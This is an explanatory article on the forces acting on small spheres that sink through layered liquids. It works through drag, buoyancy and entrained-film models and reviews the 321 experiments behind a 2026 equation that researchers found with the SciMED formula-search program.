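# An AI-Assisted Equation for Particles Sinking Through Layered Liquids

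## The September 2026 result and the forces on a sinking sphere

In September 2026 three researchers reported an equation for the force that slows, stops or briefly lifts a small sphere as it sinks from a lighter liquid into a denser one. They were Teddy Lazebnik of the University of Haifa and, from Tel Aviv University's School of Mechanical Engineering, Alex Liberzon and the research student Chen Mortenfeld. According to Ynetnews' *Israeli researchers use AI to explain why sinking particles can briefly move* (2026), they wanted to find an explicit mathematical expression for this force and see whether it would describe the motion more accurately than existing models. They used data from 321 experiments with spheres about 10 mm across and SciMED, a program that searches for formulas that fit both data and physical rules. The equation reproduces the sphere's slowing, its long stay between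 the two layers and, in some cases, its temporary rise.

The new equation corrects an older account of how things sink, which works well when the liquid has the same density throughout. The density of oceans and lakes often varies with depth because their temperature and salt content change.

### Forces in a uniform liquid

Two forces act on a submerged sphere whether or not it is moving. Gravity pulls it down, and the liquid pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of the liquid the sphere displaces (Archimedes' principle). Both forces are proportional to the sphere's volume $V_s$, so they combine into a net weight of $(\rho_s-\rho_f)V_s g$, where $\rho_s$ is the density of the sphere, $\rho_f$ is the density of the liquid, and $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s².

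Drag acts on the sphere only while it moves through the liquid, and always opposes the motion. Engineers write it as $\tfrac12\rho_f A_s C_d U^2$, where $U$ is the sphere's speed and $A_s$ is its cross-sectional area. The drag coefficient $C_d$ is a number without units that accounts for the details of the flow. It comes from measurement and changes with speed.

Added mass matters only when the speed changes. A sphere that speeds up or slows down must do the same to some of the liquid around it, so it responds to a push as if it had more mass. In an idealized liquid without friction, the added mass is half the mass of the displaced liquid. For a sphere barely denser than its surroundings, that adds nearly 50 percent to its inertia.

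There is one more term, the history force (or Basset force), which I-beams and bridges never need but sinking particles sometimes do.

Friction carries a thin layer of liquid along with the sphere's surface, and this layer takes time to adjust when the sphere changes speed. The force on the sphere at any moment therefore depends on its earlier acceleration.

Together these terms give the standard equation of motion, with $U$ positive downward and $F_H$ for the history force:

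$$\left(\rho_s+\tfrac12\rho_f\right)V_s\frac{dU}{dt}=(\rho_s-\rho_f)V_s\,g-\tfrac12\rho_f A_s C_d\,U|U|+F_H$$

The left side is inertia, including added mass. The right side contains net weight, drag and the history force. Writing $U|U|$ instead of $U^2$ keeps the drag opposed to the motion if the sphere rises.

In *Transient stratification force on particles crossing a density interface*, Verso, van Reeuwijk and Liberzon (2018) calculated each force term for a polystyrene sphere about a millimeter across, using its measured position, speed and acceleration. Added mass and the history force together were about ten times smaller than the other forces, and the researchers left both out of the model they then built.

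### Terminal velocity and the Reynolds number

A sphere released from rest has no drag on it at first, so its net weight accelerates it. Drag grows with speed until it equals the net weight, and from then on the speed stays constant. This steady speed is the terminal velocity. Setting the acceleration and the history force to zero leaves a simple balance:

$$(\rho_s-\rho_f)V_s\,g=\tfrac12\rho_f A_s C_d\,U^2$$

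To solve it for $U$ one needs the drag coefficient, which depends on the Reynolds number:

$$Re=\frac{U a}{\nu}$$

Here $a$ is the sphere's diameter (many textbooks use that letter for the radius) and $\nu$ is the kinematic viscosity, the liquid's viscosity divided by its density. The Reynolds number compares inertia with viscosity. Well below 1, viscosity dominates, as when a grain of sand sinks through syrup. The 10 mm spheres reach values in the hundreds in the upper layer, where inertia matters a good deal but the flow can still be orderly. *Bouncing behaviour of a particle settling through a density transition layer* (Wang, Kandel and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations of a sphere sinking through a layered liquid in which the flow stayed symmetric about the vertical axis up to a Reynolds number of 356. This kind of symmetry makes it reasonable to use an equation for vertical speed alone.

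For the drag coefficient, Mortenfeld, van Reeuwijk and colleagues (2025), in *Hydrodynamic coupling and retention time of inertial spheres crossing and bouncing*, used

$$C_d=\frac{11.68}{\sqrt{Re}}$$

The team calibrated the constant using eight spheres whose densities had been measured independently. A value of 11.68 best recovered those densities from the way the spheres sank, with a typical error of just under 1 kg/m³. The law is meant for Reynolds numbers from about 1 to 200, but it also reproduced the measured speeds in the upper layer, where the Reynolds number is often higher.

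### A worked example

For example, a sphere 10 mm in diameter with a density of 1115 kg/m³ might sink from an upper layer with a density of 1100 kg/m³ into a lower layer with a density of 1112 kg/m³. The kinematic viscosity is 1.5×10⁻⁶ m²/s in both layers. These values lie within the ranges that Mortenfeld's team covered with nylon spheres in salt water.

The sphere has a volume of $\pi a^3/6$ and a cross-section of $\pi a^2/4$. With these in the balance above, it becomes

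$$C_d\,U^2=\frac43\,g\,a\,\frac{\rho_s-\rho_f}{\rho_f}$$

The drag coefficient itself contains $U$, through the Reynolds number. Substituting $C_d=11.68\sqrt{\nu/(Ua)}$ and collecting the powers of $U$ gives

$$U^{3/2}=\frac{4\,g\,a^{3/2}}{3\times 11.68\,\sqrt{\nu}}\;\frac{\rho_s-\rho_f}{\rho_f}$$

The first fraction is 0.914 in both layers, in units of meters and seconds. In the upper layer the second fraction is 15/1100, or 0.01364, so $U^{3/2}$ is 0.01247. Raising that to the power 2/3 gives a terminal velocity $U_1$ of 0.054 m/s, or 54 mm/s. In the lower layer the second fraction is 3/1112, or 0.00270, so $U^{3/2}$ is 0.00247 and the terminal velocity $U_2$ is 18 mm/s.

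The sphere weighs 5.7 millinewtons, but buoyancy cancels almost all of it. Its net weight is 77 micronewtons (millionths of a newton) in the upper layer and 15 in the lower, where it is about a quarter of one percent of the full weight. Results in the lower layer are therefore very sensitive to density. If the sphere were less dense by 1 kg/m³, its net weight there would drop by a third and $U_2$ would fall from 18 to 14 mm/s, while $U_1$ would hardly change.

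The predicted speed also depends on the drag law. Verso's team used an older textbook formula, $C_d=0.4+24/Re+6/(1+\sqrt{Re})$, which gives the same 18 mm/s for the example sphere in the lower layer but only 47 mm/s in the upper.

A denser lower layer does not always mean slower sinking. In experiments by Verso and her co-workers, the lower liquid was less viscous than the upper one, and heavy glass beads sped up when they entered it. In the example, the two liquids have equal viscosities, so the sphere's sinking speed differs between them only because their densities differ.

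### The density interface

Where two layers of salt water meet, salt diffuses from one into the other, and the density changes smoothly over a short distance. This transition zone is the density interface. Mortenfeld's team defined its thickness $h$ as the depth range that contains 98 percent of the density change, and in their experiments it was between 10 and 50 mm. Unlike the boundary between oil and water, this interface has no surface tension that could stop a sphere, because the two liquids can mix completely.

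Liquid inside the interface has a tendency to return to its own level. Push a small parcel of it downward and it finds itself among denser liquid, so it floats back up, overshoots, sinks again and keeps bobbing. The rate of this motion is the buoyancy frequency:

$$N=\sqrt{\frac{g\,(\rho_2-\rho_1)}{h\,\rho_0}}$$

with $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ for the densities of the upper and lower layers and $\rho_0$ for their average. If the interface in the example is 20 mm thick, $N$ is 2.3 per second, and one full bob takes $2\pi/N$, or 2.7 seconds.

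The Froude number compares the sphere's speed with this tendency:

$$Fr=\frac{U}{N a}$$

The Froude number can also be read as the time the layered liquid needs to respond, $1/N$, divided by the time the sphere takes to sink its own diameter. For the example sphere, entering at 54 mm/s, these times are 0.43 and 0.19 seconds, which gives a ratio of 2.3. At a high Froude number, the sphere has moved on before the liquid it displaced can return. Verso and her co-workers argue that below about 1, the liquid has time to settle back as the sphere passes.

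| Example sphere | Upper layer | Lower layer |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid density (kg/m³) | 1100 | 1112 |
| Net weight (micronewtons) | 77 | 15 |
| Terminal velocity (mm/s) | 54 | 18 |
| Reynolds number | 358 | 122 |
| Drag coefficient | 0.62 | 1.06 |
| Froude number, for $h$ = 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.8 |

### Where the standard equation fails

If the standard equation also held inside the interface, with $\rho_f$ as the local density at each depth, the sphere's net weight would shrink from 77 to 15 micronewtons as it sank, and its speed would fall smoothly from $U_1$ to $U_2$. Simon Keren, Lazebnik and Liberzon (2023), in *Improved Prediction of Settling Behaviour of Solid Particles through Machine Learning Analysis*, draw this decline as the reference case for a sphere with no extra resistance.

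How long should the crossing take? If the sphere moves at the local terminal velocity at every depth, and the density rises evenly across the interface, Mortenfeld's team obtain

$$\tau_{smooth}=\frac{3h}{U_1+\sqrt{U_1U_2}+U_2}$$

The example sphere would take an estimated 0.58 seconds to cross a 20 mm interface. This estimate is slightly idealized because, with added mass included, the sphere needs around half a second to adjust its speed. It would therefore leave the interface moving faster than 18 mm/s and slow to that speed afterward.

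The sphere could not sink more slowly than 18 mm/s. Below that speed the drag is less than 15 micronewtons, and the net weight is at least 15 micronewtons everywhere in the tank, so the sphere would speed up. Added mass and the history force do not change this, because both act to keep a slowing sphere moving. The sphere could not stop either, because at zero speed there is no drag and the net weight still pulls it down.

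Real spheres do all of these things. Verso's team saw polystyrene spheres slow to well below their terminal velocity in either layer, then take tens to hundreds of diameters to recover. Mortenfeld's team found that some spheres crossed smoothly, but most slowed to below $U_2$, a few came to rest, and some moved upward before sinking again, which is called bouncing. Bouncing is easy to confuse with the more ordinary behavior of a sphere whose density is between those of the two layers, which floats at the level where the liquid matches its density. Wang's team ruled this out in their own experiments by using 10 mm nylon spheres that were denser than both layers and so had no level at which to float, and some of them still rose.

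Retention time, which is how long a sphere takes to cross the interface and recover its steady sinking speed, varies widely. Mortenfeld's team measured a fraction of a second for smooth crossings, around 10 seconds for spheres that slowed greatly before speeding up again, and 30 to 150 seconds for those that bounced.

Something else must be pushing up. The usual remedy is to add one more term, $F_S$, to the equation of motion:

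$$\left(\rho_s+\tfrac12\rho_f\right)V_s\frac{dU}{dt}=(\rho_s-\rho_f)V_s\,g-\tfrac12\rho_f A_s C_d\,U|U|+F_H-F_S$$

This is the stratification force, which the 2026 equation describes. Researchers commonly attribute it to lighter liquid that the sphere drags down from the upper layer, though they still argue over the details. Nobody measures it directly. Verso and her co-workers calculated the other terms from a sphere's recorded path and took $F_S$ to be the remainder, which reached about half the drag for one of their polystyrene spheres. A force calculated this way includes any error in the other terms, including error from the choice of drag law, which alone changed $U_1$ by 12 percent in the example above.

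In the lower layer, an upward force of only 15 micronewtons holds the example sphere still, and any greater force lifts it.

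## How dragged-down liquid slows, stops or lifts a sphere

Two to three drops of upper-layer liquid would supply those 15 micronewtons and hold the sphere still if they stayed attached to it. In the example, this liquid is 12 kg/m³ lighter than the lower layer, so each cubic millimeter dragged into the lower layer gets a net upward push of 0.12 micronewtons. Holding the sphere still therefore takes about 130 cubic millimeters, a quarter of the sphere's own volume.

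A sinking sphere drags liquid along with it, some in a thin layer that friction carries with its surface (the boundary layer) and more in the wake behind it. In the upper layer, this liquid has the same density as its surroundings, so it adds no buoyancy. Below the interface, it is lighter than its surroundings and pulls the sphere upward for as long as it stays attached.

### The stages of a bounce

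Mortenfeld's team recorded the motion of the sphere and the liquid around it at the same time. They used particle image velocimetry, which tracks tiny particles suspended in the liquid from one camera frame to the next. One of their sequences shows a bouncing sphere with a Reynolds number of 186 in the upper layer and 18 in the lower layer.

At first, a wake of upper-layer liquid travels down with the sphere into the lower layer. This entrained liquid is lighter than its new surroundings, so it slows while the sphere keeps sinking. The wake then reverses, separates from the sphere and rises back toward the interface, and the sphere slows sharply. During this stage, the surrounding liquid gets denser and the wake stops following the sphere, but the images are too coarse to show how much each change contributes to the slowing.

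When the returning wake reaches the interface, it distorts the interface and makes it oscillate at the buoyancy frequency. Researchers call this an internal splash. As the interface settles back, nearby liquid moves upward and carries the almost motionless sphere with it.

A thin film of light liquid remains on the sphere after the wake has left. Mortenfeld's team saw the sphere and film rise together at almost the same speed and concluded that they rise because together they are buoyant. Once enough of the film has drained away, the sphere is heavy enough to sink again.

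They also point out that the sphere's velocity passes smoothly through zero, without the jolt that a sudden push from the wake would cause. This is weaker evidence, because any force that builds up gradually produces a smooth velocity curve, including the force from a steady upward current.

### Two coupled equations

The entrained-film model treats the sphere and its light liquid as one body whose volume changes. Its first equation gives the speed:

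$$(\rho_sV_s+\rho_1V_e)\frac{dU}{dt}=(\rho_s-\rho_f)V_s\,g-(\rho_f-\rho_1)V_e\,g-\tfrac12\rho_fA_sC_d\,U|U|$$

Here $V_e$ is the volume of entrained liquid, and $\rho_f$ is again the local density. The left side is the combined mass of the sphere and film times their acceleration. The right side contains the sphere's net weight, the film's buoyancy and the drag. The film's buoyancy is this model's version of the stratification force, $F_S=(\rho_f-\rho_1)V_e\,g$. It is zero in the upper layer, where $\rho_f$ equals $\rho_1$.

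The second equation keeps account of the film:

$$\frac{dV_e}{dt}=\tilde\beta V_s\,\frac{U\,|d\rho_f/dy|}{\rho_2-\rho_1}-\alpha_dV_e$$

The first term on the right is entrainment, which occurs only while the sphere sinks. It depends on the sphere's speed and on how steeply the density changes with depth $y$, so it is zero in a uniform layer. The number $\tilde\beta$ sets how efficiently the sphere collects liquid. Without drainage, a sphere that crosses the whole interface collects a volume of exactly $\tilde\beta V_s$, whatever its speed or the interface's thickness. A $\tilde\beta$ of 0.3 would leave the sphere with a film equal to 30 percent of its own volume.

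The second term describes drainage. The film loses a fraction $\alpha_d$ of its volume per second, so it shrinks exponentially once the sphere is below the interface.

A sphere that crosses the interface quickly collects nearly all of $\tilde\beta V_s$ before much of it drains, while a slow crossing gives the film time to drain. This could explain why spheres in the simulations in *Effect of layer thickness for the bounce of a particle* (2023) did not bounce if the interface was more than ten diameters thick. The bounce also disappeared at very thin interfaces, which is harder to explain with a film whose total volume before drainage does not depend on the interface's thickness.

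Mortenfeld's team solved the two equations numerically and compared the results with two measured trajectories. For a sphere that bounced, the model reproduced when the sphere turned around and how it recovered. For one that slowed without bouncing, the model reproduced the sphere's lowest speed and how quickly it recovered.

### The stopping condition

Suppose the sphere has reached the lower layer and has just come to rest. With no speed there is no drag, so only the net weight and the film's buoyancy remain. The sphere will start to rise if

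$$(\rho_2-\rho_1)V_e\,g>(\rho_s-\rho_2)V_s\,g$$

Dividing both sides by $(\rho_2-\rho_1)\,g$ gives the stopping condition:

$$V_e>\varphi_c\,V_s\quad\text{with}\quad\varphi_c=\frac{\rho_s-\rho_2}{\rho_2-\rho_1}$$

For the example sphere, $\varphi_c$ is 3/12, or 0.25. Spread evenly over the surface, that much liquid makes a film 0.39 mm thick.

The sphere would need much more film higher up. Halfway through the interface, the surrounding density is 1106 kg/m³, so the sphere is 9 kg/m³ denser than its surroundings and the film is only 6 kg/m³ lighter. The film would need one and a half times the sphere's volume to offset the sphere's excess weight. The required volume falls to a quarter of the sphere's only at the bottom of the interface.

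A smaller film slows the sphere without stopping it. At the lowest speed, $U_{min}$, the acceleration is zero, so drag balances whatever net weight the film leaves uncancelled. With the drag law used here, drag is proportional to $U^{3/2}$. Dividing this balance by the one for a sphere with no film, and solving for the lowest speed, gives

$$U_{min}=U_2\left(1-\frac{V_e}{\varphi_c\,V_s}\right)^{2/3}$$

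| Entrained volume, as a share of the sphere's | Thickness as an even film | Example sphere in the lower layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | sinks at 18 mm/s |
| 0.10 | 0.16 mm | slows to 13 mm/s |
| 0.20 | 0.31 mm | slows to 6 mm/s |
| 0.25 | 0.39 mm | stops |
| 0.30 | 0.46 mm | rises, with a net upward force of 3 micronewtons |

The thickness of the boundary layer gives a rough check on whether a sphere could carry this much liquid. A common estimate of that thickness is the diameter divided by $\sqrt{Re}$, which in the upper layer is 10 mm divided by $\sqrt{358}$, or 0.53 mm. If the sphere took the whole boundary layer down with it, the film would equal 35 percent of the sphere's volume, more than enough to lift it. It would actually take less, because liquid near the outer edge of the boundary layer hardly moves with the sphere.

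In experiments, Wang and colleagues saw bouncing only when the Reynolds number in the lower layer was below 30, and the highest threshold in their simulations was 46. The example sphere has a Reynolds number of 122 there, so it probably would not bounce. In the same two liquids, a sphere at the threshold of 30 would be only 0.37 kg/m³ denser than the lower layer. A film 0.05 mm thick, about a tenth of the estimated boundary-layer thickness, could hold it up. If the threshold carries over to these liquids, either most of the boundary layer is gone by the time a sphere might stop, or film buoyancy is not the whole explanation.

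The condition resembles an older rule based on density alone. *Critical density triplets for the arrestment of a sphere falling* (2022) describes a critical sphere density for any pair of liquid layers. A sphere of that density stops for a moment, a less dense one bounces, and a denser one sinks through. In the film model, a denser sphere can still bounce if it drags down enough liquid.

### Viscosity and the parameter Π

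The density rule worked fairly well for the spheres that Mortenfeld's team dropped through salt water. But in mixtures of water and glycerol, a syrupy liquid, spheres well above the critical density still bounced.

Mortenfeld's team attribute this to viscosity. A more viscous upper layer thickens the boundary layer, so the sphere can carry more light liquid down. A more viscous lower layer increases drag at a given speed, which changes how the sphere slows after it enters that layer.

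To sort trajectories using properties known in advance, the team defined

$$\Pi=\left(\frac{U_2}{U_1}\right)^{3/2}=\sqrt{\frac{\nu_1}{\nu_2}}\;\frac{\rho_s-\rho_2}{\rho_s-\rho_1}$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the kinematic viscosities of the two layers. The second form comes from the terminal-velocity balance, leaving out the factor $\rho_1/\rho_2$, which is close to 1. For the example sphere $\Pi$ is 0.2. Spheres with a larger $\Pi$ tend to cross smoothly, and those with $\Pi$ close to zero tend to bounce.

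If the layers have equal viscosities, $\Pi$ equals $\varphi_c/(1+\varphi_c)$, so it contains the same information as $\varphi_c$. Otherwise, it also includes the effect of the viscosity ratio, which fits only one of the two effects. In the example, doubling the upper layer's viscosity raises $\Pi$ from 0.20 to 0.28, which suggests a smoother crossing. But it would also thicken the boundary layer from 0.53 to 0.84 mm, which should make stopping easier according to the film argument.

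Adding glycerol makes a liquid both denser and more viscous, so the lower layer in the glycerol experiments is the more viscous one, which reduces $\Pi$. The good agreement in those experiments therefore does not show what would happen if only the upper layer became more viscous.

### Why heavier spheres go deeper

Where a sphere reaches its lowest speed depends on how far it travels before the film drains. At an average speed $\bar U$, it carries the film roughly $\bar U/\alpha_d$, a distance called the detachment length.

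A light sphere enters the lower layer slowly and needs little distance to stop. Its film is still almost intact, so the upward pull stays nearly constant and the sphere stops close to the interface. A heavy sphere arrives faster and travels farther while it slows. Its film drains on the way, which weakens the pull, so it reaches its lowest speed deeper, and that speed is closer to $U_2$.

Mortenfeld's team found that the change in speed per unit of depth separates bouncing spheres from the others much better than the change per second does. This is partly because the change per unit of depth equals the acceleration divided by the speed. It therefore grows without limit as the speed approaches zero, and every bouncing sphere's speed passes through zero.

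### How long the sphere stays

For retention time, Mortenfeld's team propose adding a drainage time to the time for a smooth crossing:

$$\tau\approx\tau_{smooth}+C\,T_{drain},\qquad T_{drain}=\frac{\rho_2\nu_2}{\Delta\rho\,g\,a}$$

Here $\Delta\rho$ is the density difference between the layers and $C$ is a fitted number. The drainage time increases with the lower layer's viscosity, because a viscous film slides off more slowly. Spheres in the glycerol mixtures stayed two to eight times longer than those in salt water. After the team subtracted $\tau_{smooth}$ and divided the remainder by $T_{drain}$, the results from both kinds of liquid fell on one curve, so the formula seems to describe how retention depends on viscosity.

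It does much less well as a prediction in seconds. For the example,

$$T_{drain}=\frac{1112\times1.5\times10^{-6}}{12\times9.81\times0.01}=0.0014\ \text{seconds}$$

With this drainage time, $C$ would have to be roughly 20,000 to 100,000 to match the 30 to 150 seconds that bouncing spheres stayed. For a sphere that slows greatly without bouncing and stays about 10 seconds, $C$ would be around 7,000. The team call $a$ the radius in this formula and the diameter elsewhere, but using the radius would only halve these numbers.

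So $C$ varies, rising with how much the sphere slowed, as measured by $1-U_{min}/U_1$. The formula therefore needs an observation of the crossing, although Mortenfeld's team present it as a way to predict retention from the properties of the sphere and liquids.

The thickness of the film, which the team did not measure, probably accounts for much of $C$. By a standard rough estimate, a film of thickness $\delta$ drains under gravity in about $T_{drain}(a/\delta)^2$. The 0.39 mm film that would stop the example sphere drains in about one second. A 0.07 mm film lasts nearly 30 seconds, but it can hold only a sphere no more than about 0.5 kg/m³ denser than the lower layer. Long stays are therefore plausible for spheres that barely sink in the lower liquid, but the example sphere would lose the film it needs within a few seconds at most.

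Spheres also regain speed slowly, which suggests that something still slows them well after the minimum. For eight spheres of known density, the team fitted the recovery with an exponential approach to $U_2$. The time constant was 3 to 4 seconds for spheres that had only slowed and 18 to 33 seconds for those that had bounced. If drag and inertia alone controlled the recovery, the example sphere would have a time constant of about half a second.

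### What the model has yet to predict

The model's main weakness is that it does not predict $V_e$. Mortenfeld's team instead measured each sphere's lowest speed and used the equation for $U_{min}$ to calculate how much entrained liquid would account for it. By this calculation, any sphere that bounced must have more than the critical volume, and any sphere that slowed below $U_2$ must have some film. If another upward force acted on the sphere, the calculation would attribute its effect to light liquid.

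The relation between $\Pi$ and film volume has the same limitation, since the team fitted it to volumes they inferred this way. They acknowledge this and suggest addressing it with boundary-layer theory or by measuring film thickness directly.

The speed equation also leaves out the usual added mass. The example sphere has a mass of 584 milligrams, and the film that would stop it, 144 milligrams. The standard added mass for the sphere alone would be another 291 milligrams, twice the mass of the film. Including it would increase the total inertia by 40 percent, so the sphere would slow more gradually and travel deeper. The stopping condition would stay the same, because it depends only on the forces on a sphere at rest. But the fitted values of $\tilde\beta$ and $\alpha_d$ may partly make up for the missing mass, which makes them harder to interpret physically.

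The drag term also treats the surrounding liquid as still, although the flow images show it moving upward during the internal splash. An upward current with speed $U_2$ could support a sphere even without a film. For the sphere at Wang's threshold, that speed would be only 4.5 mm/s.

### Buoyant liquid or an upward jet

Research on steady sinking gives another reason to doubt that film buoyancy is the whole explanation. Zhang, Mercier and Magnaudet (2019), in *Core mechanisms of drag enhancement on bodies settling in a stratified fluid*, simulated a sphere sinking through liquid whose density increases steadily with depth. They split the extra drag mathematically into separate contributions. Within the range they simulated, most of it generally came from the way buoyancy changes the liquid's vorticity, or local spinning motion, rather than from the buoyancy of the dragged-down liquid.

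A sinking sphere bends the levels of equal density downward, which puts lighter liquid beside heavier liquid. The heavier liquid sinks and the lighter liquid rises, so the liquid between them starts to turn. At the Reynolds numbers considered here, this motion includes a narrow upward jet behind the sphere. This flow changes the pressure and friction on the sphere's surface, which adds drag even if little light liquid remains attached.

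In the conference abstract *Mechanisms of drag enhancement on bodies settling in a linearly stratified fluid*, Magnaudet, Zhang and Mercier report that the main source of extra drag depends on the Reynolds number. For substances that diffuse slowly, as salt does in water, vorticity dominates below a Reynolds number of around 1000 and dragged-down liquid dominates above it. The 10 mm spheres have Reynolds numbers of a few hundred or less, which puts them in the range where vorticity dominates.

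However, these simulations kept the sphere's speed constant in a steady density gradient. A sphere crossing a thin interface slows within seconds and drags down light liquid from a uniform layer above, so film buoyancy could matter more there. Some evidence from interfaces still supports the vorticity explanation. In *Retention of rising droplets in density stratification* (2019), the extra force on drops when they moved slowest followed the scaling that Zhang and colleagues derived for the vorticity contribution.

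Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, having studied bouncing itself in experiments and simulations with spheres of the same size and material. They distinguished the force due to the wake's buoyancy from the force due to the flow structure. Buoyancy supplied most of the extra drag at first. By the time the sphere reversed, most of the light liquid had detached, and the force associated with the upward jet was critical. They concluded that a sphere cannot bounce without the jet.

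Both groups agree that light liquid slows the sphere early on and that the wake leaves before the sphere rises, but they disagree about what then pushes it up. The force calculation by Wang and colleagues is stronger evidence than the images from Mortenfeld's team, because the images show a film moving with the sphere but not how much of the force comes from it. The balance may also differ between salt water and the more viscous glycerol mixtures.

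The laser light used to measure the flow can affect a bounce. Wang and colleagues found that it warmed the liquid next to a lingering sphere. The warmed liquid rose, which increased the drag and kept the sphere at the interface longer. They considered the images reliable for the shape of the flow, but retention times measured under such light could be too long.

An experiment with liquids that do not mix supports the early, buoyant stage. In *On the dynamics of aligned inertial particles settling*, Kang, Best and Chamorro (2024) dropped 4 mm glass spheres through ethanol into oil. The spheres were slowest just below the boundary, with ethanol visibly trailing behind them. Their minimum speed was lower when the ethanol layer was deeper, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the spheres dragging down more ethanol. Several spheres were released per second, so the wakes of neighboring spheres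 may have affected the speeds. The spheres were also too heavy to bounce.

*Wake instability past a sphere settling in a strongly stratified fluid* (Mo, Mercier and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to examine how the jet can become unstable in strongly layered liquids. An unsteady jet could push a sphere sideways, which neither the film model nor any other equation for vertical speed alone can describe.

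## The 321 experiments

The researchers derived the 2026 equation from recordings of 321 spheres, each sinking alone through a tank of layered liquid. Ynetnews only outlines the experiments, but Mortenfeld's team had already published a much fuller account of what is evidently the same data set. Both accounts describe 321 releases, spheres about 10 mm across, the same two kinds of liquid, laser light and a camera running at up to 500 frames a second. Mortenfeld and Liberzon took part in both studies. The accounts differ on what the spheres were made of and how precisely the camera tracked them, and only the new paper could confirm that the data set is the same.

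### The tank and the liquids

Mortenfeld's team filled the tank with the lighter liquid first and then pumped the denser liquid in from below, which lifted the lighter liquid without much mixing. Verso and colleagues filled a tank 200 mm square and 300 mm deep in the same way, pumping 10 to 40 milliliters a minute. At those rates, filling the lower half alone takes between two and a half and ten hours.

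The interface keeps thickening afterward, as salt diffuses across it. Simon Keren and colleagues reported growth of less than 10 mm a day in a similar tank, using Epsom salt, which diffuses more slowly than table salt. A thin interface should thicken faster than that. Table salt diffuses through water at about 1.5×10⁻⁹ m²/s, so a perfectly sharp boundary would grow to 10 mm, the smallest thickness in the experiments, in about 26 minutes and to 50 mm, the largest, in about 11 hours. By the same estimate, an interface that started at 10 mm would exceed 30 mm after fifty releases at five-minute intervals, so one value of $h$ cannot be used for a whole day of experiments.

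The team ran one series in salt water and another in water-glycerol mixtures. Salt, unlike glycerol, makes water only slightly more viscous. At 20 °C, a glycerol mixture with a density of 1100 kg/m³ has a kinematic viscosity of about 3.4×10⁻⁶ m²/s, more than twice the value in the salt-water example. In the glycerol series, the team kept the Reynolds numbers in a similar range and varied the Froude numbers.

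### The spheres

The team used three types of plastic sphere. The uncertainties here are 95 percent intervals, and the last column gives the uncertainty in net weight that results from the uncertainty in density.

| Material | Diameter (mm) | Density (kg/m³) | Uncertainty in net weight (micronewtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nylon | 9.546 ± 0.021 | 1133 ± 10 | 45 |
| Nylon | 10.024 ± 0.012 | 1109 ± 12 | 62 |
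| Cellulose acetate | 9.769 ± 0.095 | 1214 ± 22 | 105 |

The example sphere has a net weight of 15 micronewtons in the lower layer, so the listed densities are far too rough for calculating forces.

Ynetnews captioned a photograph as showing "a tiny metal sphere" passing between the layers. If the photograph comes from these experiments, the caption is almost certainly wrong. A solid steel sphere 10 mm across would sink at about 1.4 m/s and cross a 20 mm interface in 14 milliseconds, or seven camera frames. A density difference of a few kilograms per cubic meter would not visibly affect it.

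### Releases and recording

The team waited five minutes between releases to let the liquid come to rest. That is twice the longest retention time they measured and more than a hundred full oscillations of the interface in the example. A sphere that follows too closely meets an interface that the previous one has distorted. Simon Keren and colleagues could not always prevent this. They released spheres about 1 mm across from a pipette, and some came out only 10 to 100 diameters apart.

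A laser beam spread into a thin vertical sheet lit the sphere and the tracer particles around it for the camera.

Few earlier experiments combined so many releases with tracking through the interface. According to Simon Keren and colleagues, previous detailed studies followed between 5 and 50 particles each, and Verso and colleagues tracked 55. Keren's group collected thousands of trajectories, but light bends where the density changes, so their spheres appeared as smeared ellipses inside the interface. The group could not measure speed there, so they studied the delay time, which is how much longer a sphere took than it would have without any extra force.

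Verso and colleagues avoided the smearing by adding ethanol to the upper layer and Epsom salt to the lower one until both bent light equally. Even without this matching, the problem is milder with the 10 mm spheres. They are ten times as wide, so a given distortion is a smaller fraction of the image. The density difference in the salt-water example is also less than a third of the smallest that Simon Keren's group used.

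### What the spheres did

Mortenfeld's team analyzed 309 of the 321 releases. Of those, 33 spheres bounced, 18 in salt water and 15 in glycerol mixtures. Another 270 slowed to a minimum speed and then sped up without reversing, and 6 stopped. Ynetnews reports that the researchers analyzed all 321 for the new study, so it may include the 12 trajectories that Mortenfeld's team left out earlier.

The three counts add up to 309, which leaves no separate group for the spheres that crossed smoothly. Presumably they are among the 270, with a dip in speed too shallow to delay them much. That group would then range from quick, smooth crossings to spheres that nearly stopped. The bouncing spheres make up only 11 percent of the trajectories, so a formula could fit most of this data set well and still get bouncing wrong.

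Retention times also depend on where timing starts and stops. In one analysis, Mortenfeld's team timed each sphere from 10 cm above the interface to 10 cm below it. The example sphere would take about 7 seconds to sink that far even with no extra force, so the fraction of a second that the team report for smooth crossings must refer to a much shorter distance.

Reynolds numbers ranged from 110 to 387 in the upper layer and from 0.1 to 228 in the lower. At the viscosity of the salt-water example, the upper-layer values correspond to speeds of 17 to 58 mm/s and to spheres only about 3 to 17 kg/m³ denser than the surrounding liquid. The lowest values in the lower layer are harder to accept, because at a Reynolds number of 0.1 in the same liquid, a sphere would need almost two hours to sink 10 cm. These values probably come from a calculation, or from spheres that were still speeding up when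 they left the camera's view.

Some spheres bounced with a lower-layer Reynolds number of about 60, twice the limit that Wang's team had found in their experiments. Bouncing occurred only when the Froude number in the lower layer was 0.6 or less, but many spheres below that value did not bounce. Mortenfeld's team got a better separation by dividing the lower-layer Froude number by the upper-layer one. The buoyancy frequency and the diameter cancel, which leaves the same velocity ratio that defines $\Pi$:

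$$\frac{Fr_2}{Fr_1}=\frac{U_2}{U_1}\approx0.142$$

Spheres below this ratio tend to bounce. The line put 8 of 296 spheres on the wrong side. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that no sphere bounces would be wrong only about 33 times. The example sphere has a ratio of 0.33, well on the non-bouncing side.

### From positions to forces

The camera records only where the sphere is. At 500 frames a second, the frames are $\Delta t=0.002$ seconds apart, and the simplest way to get the speed and acceleration at frame $i$ is to compare neighboring positions $y$:

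$$U_i=\frac{y_{i+1}-y_{i-1}}{2\,\Delta t},\qquad \left(\frac{dU}{dt}\right)_i=\frac{y_{i+1}-2y_i+y_{i-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

The second formula divides by $\Delta t^2$, which is very small, so it greatly magnifies any error in position. If each position has an independent random error $\sigma$, the acceleration has an error of $\sqrt6\,\sigma/\Delta t^2$.

The stratification force is the remainder in the equation of motion, so that error in acceleration causes an error in the force. The force error is the acceleration error times the sum of the sphere's mass and its added mass, which is 875 milligrams for the example sphere.

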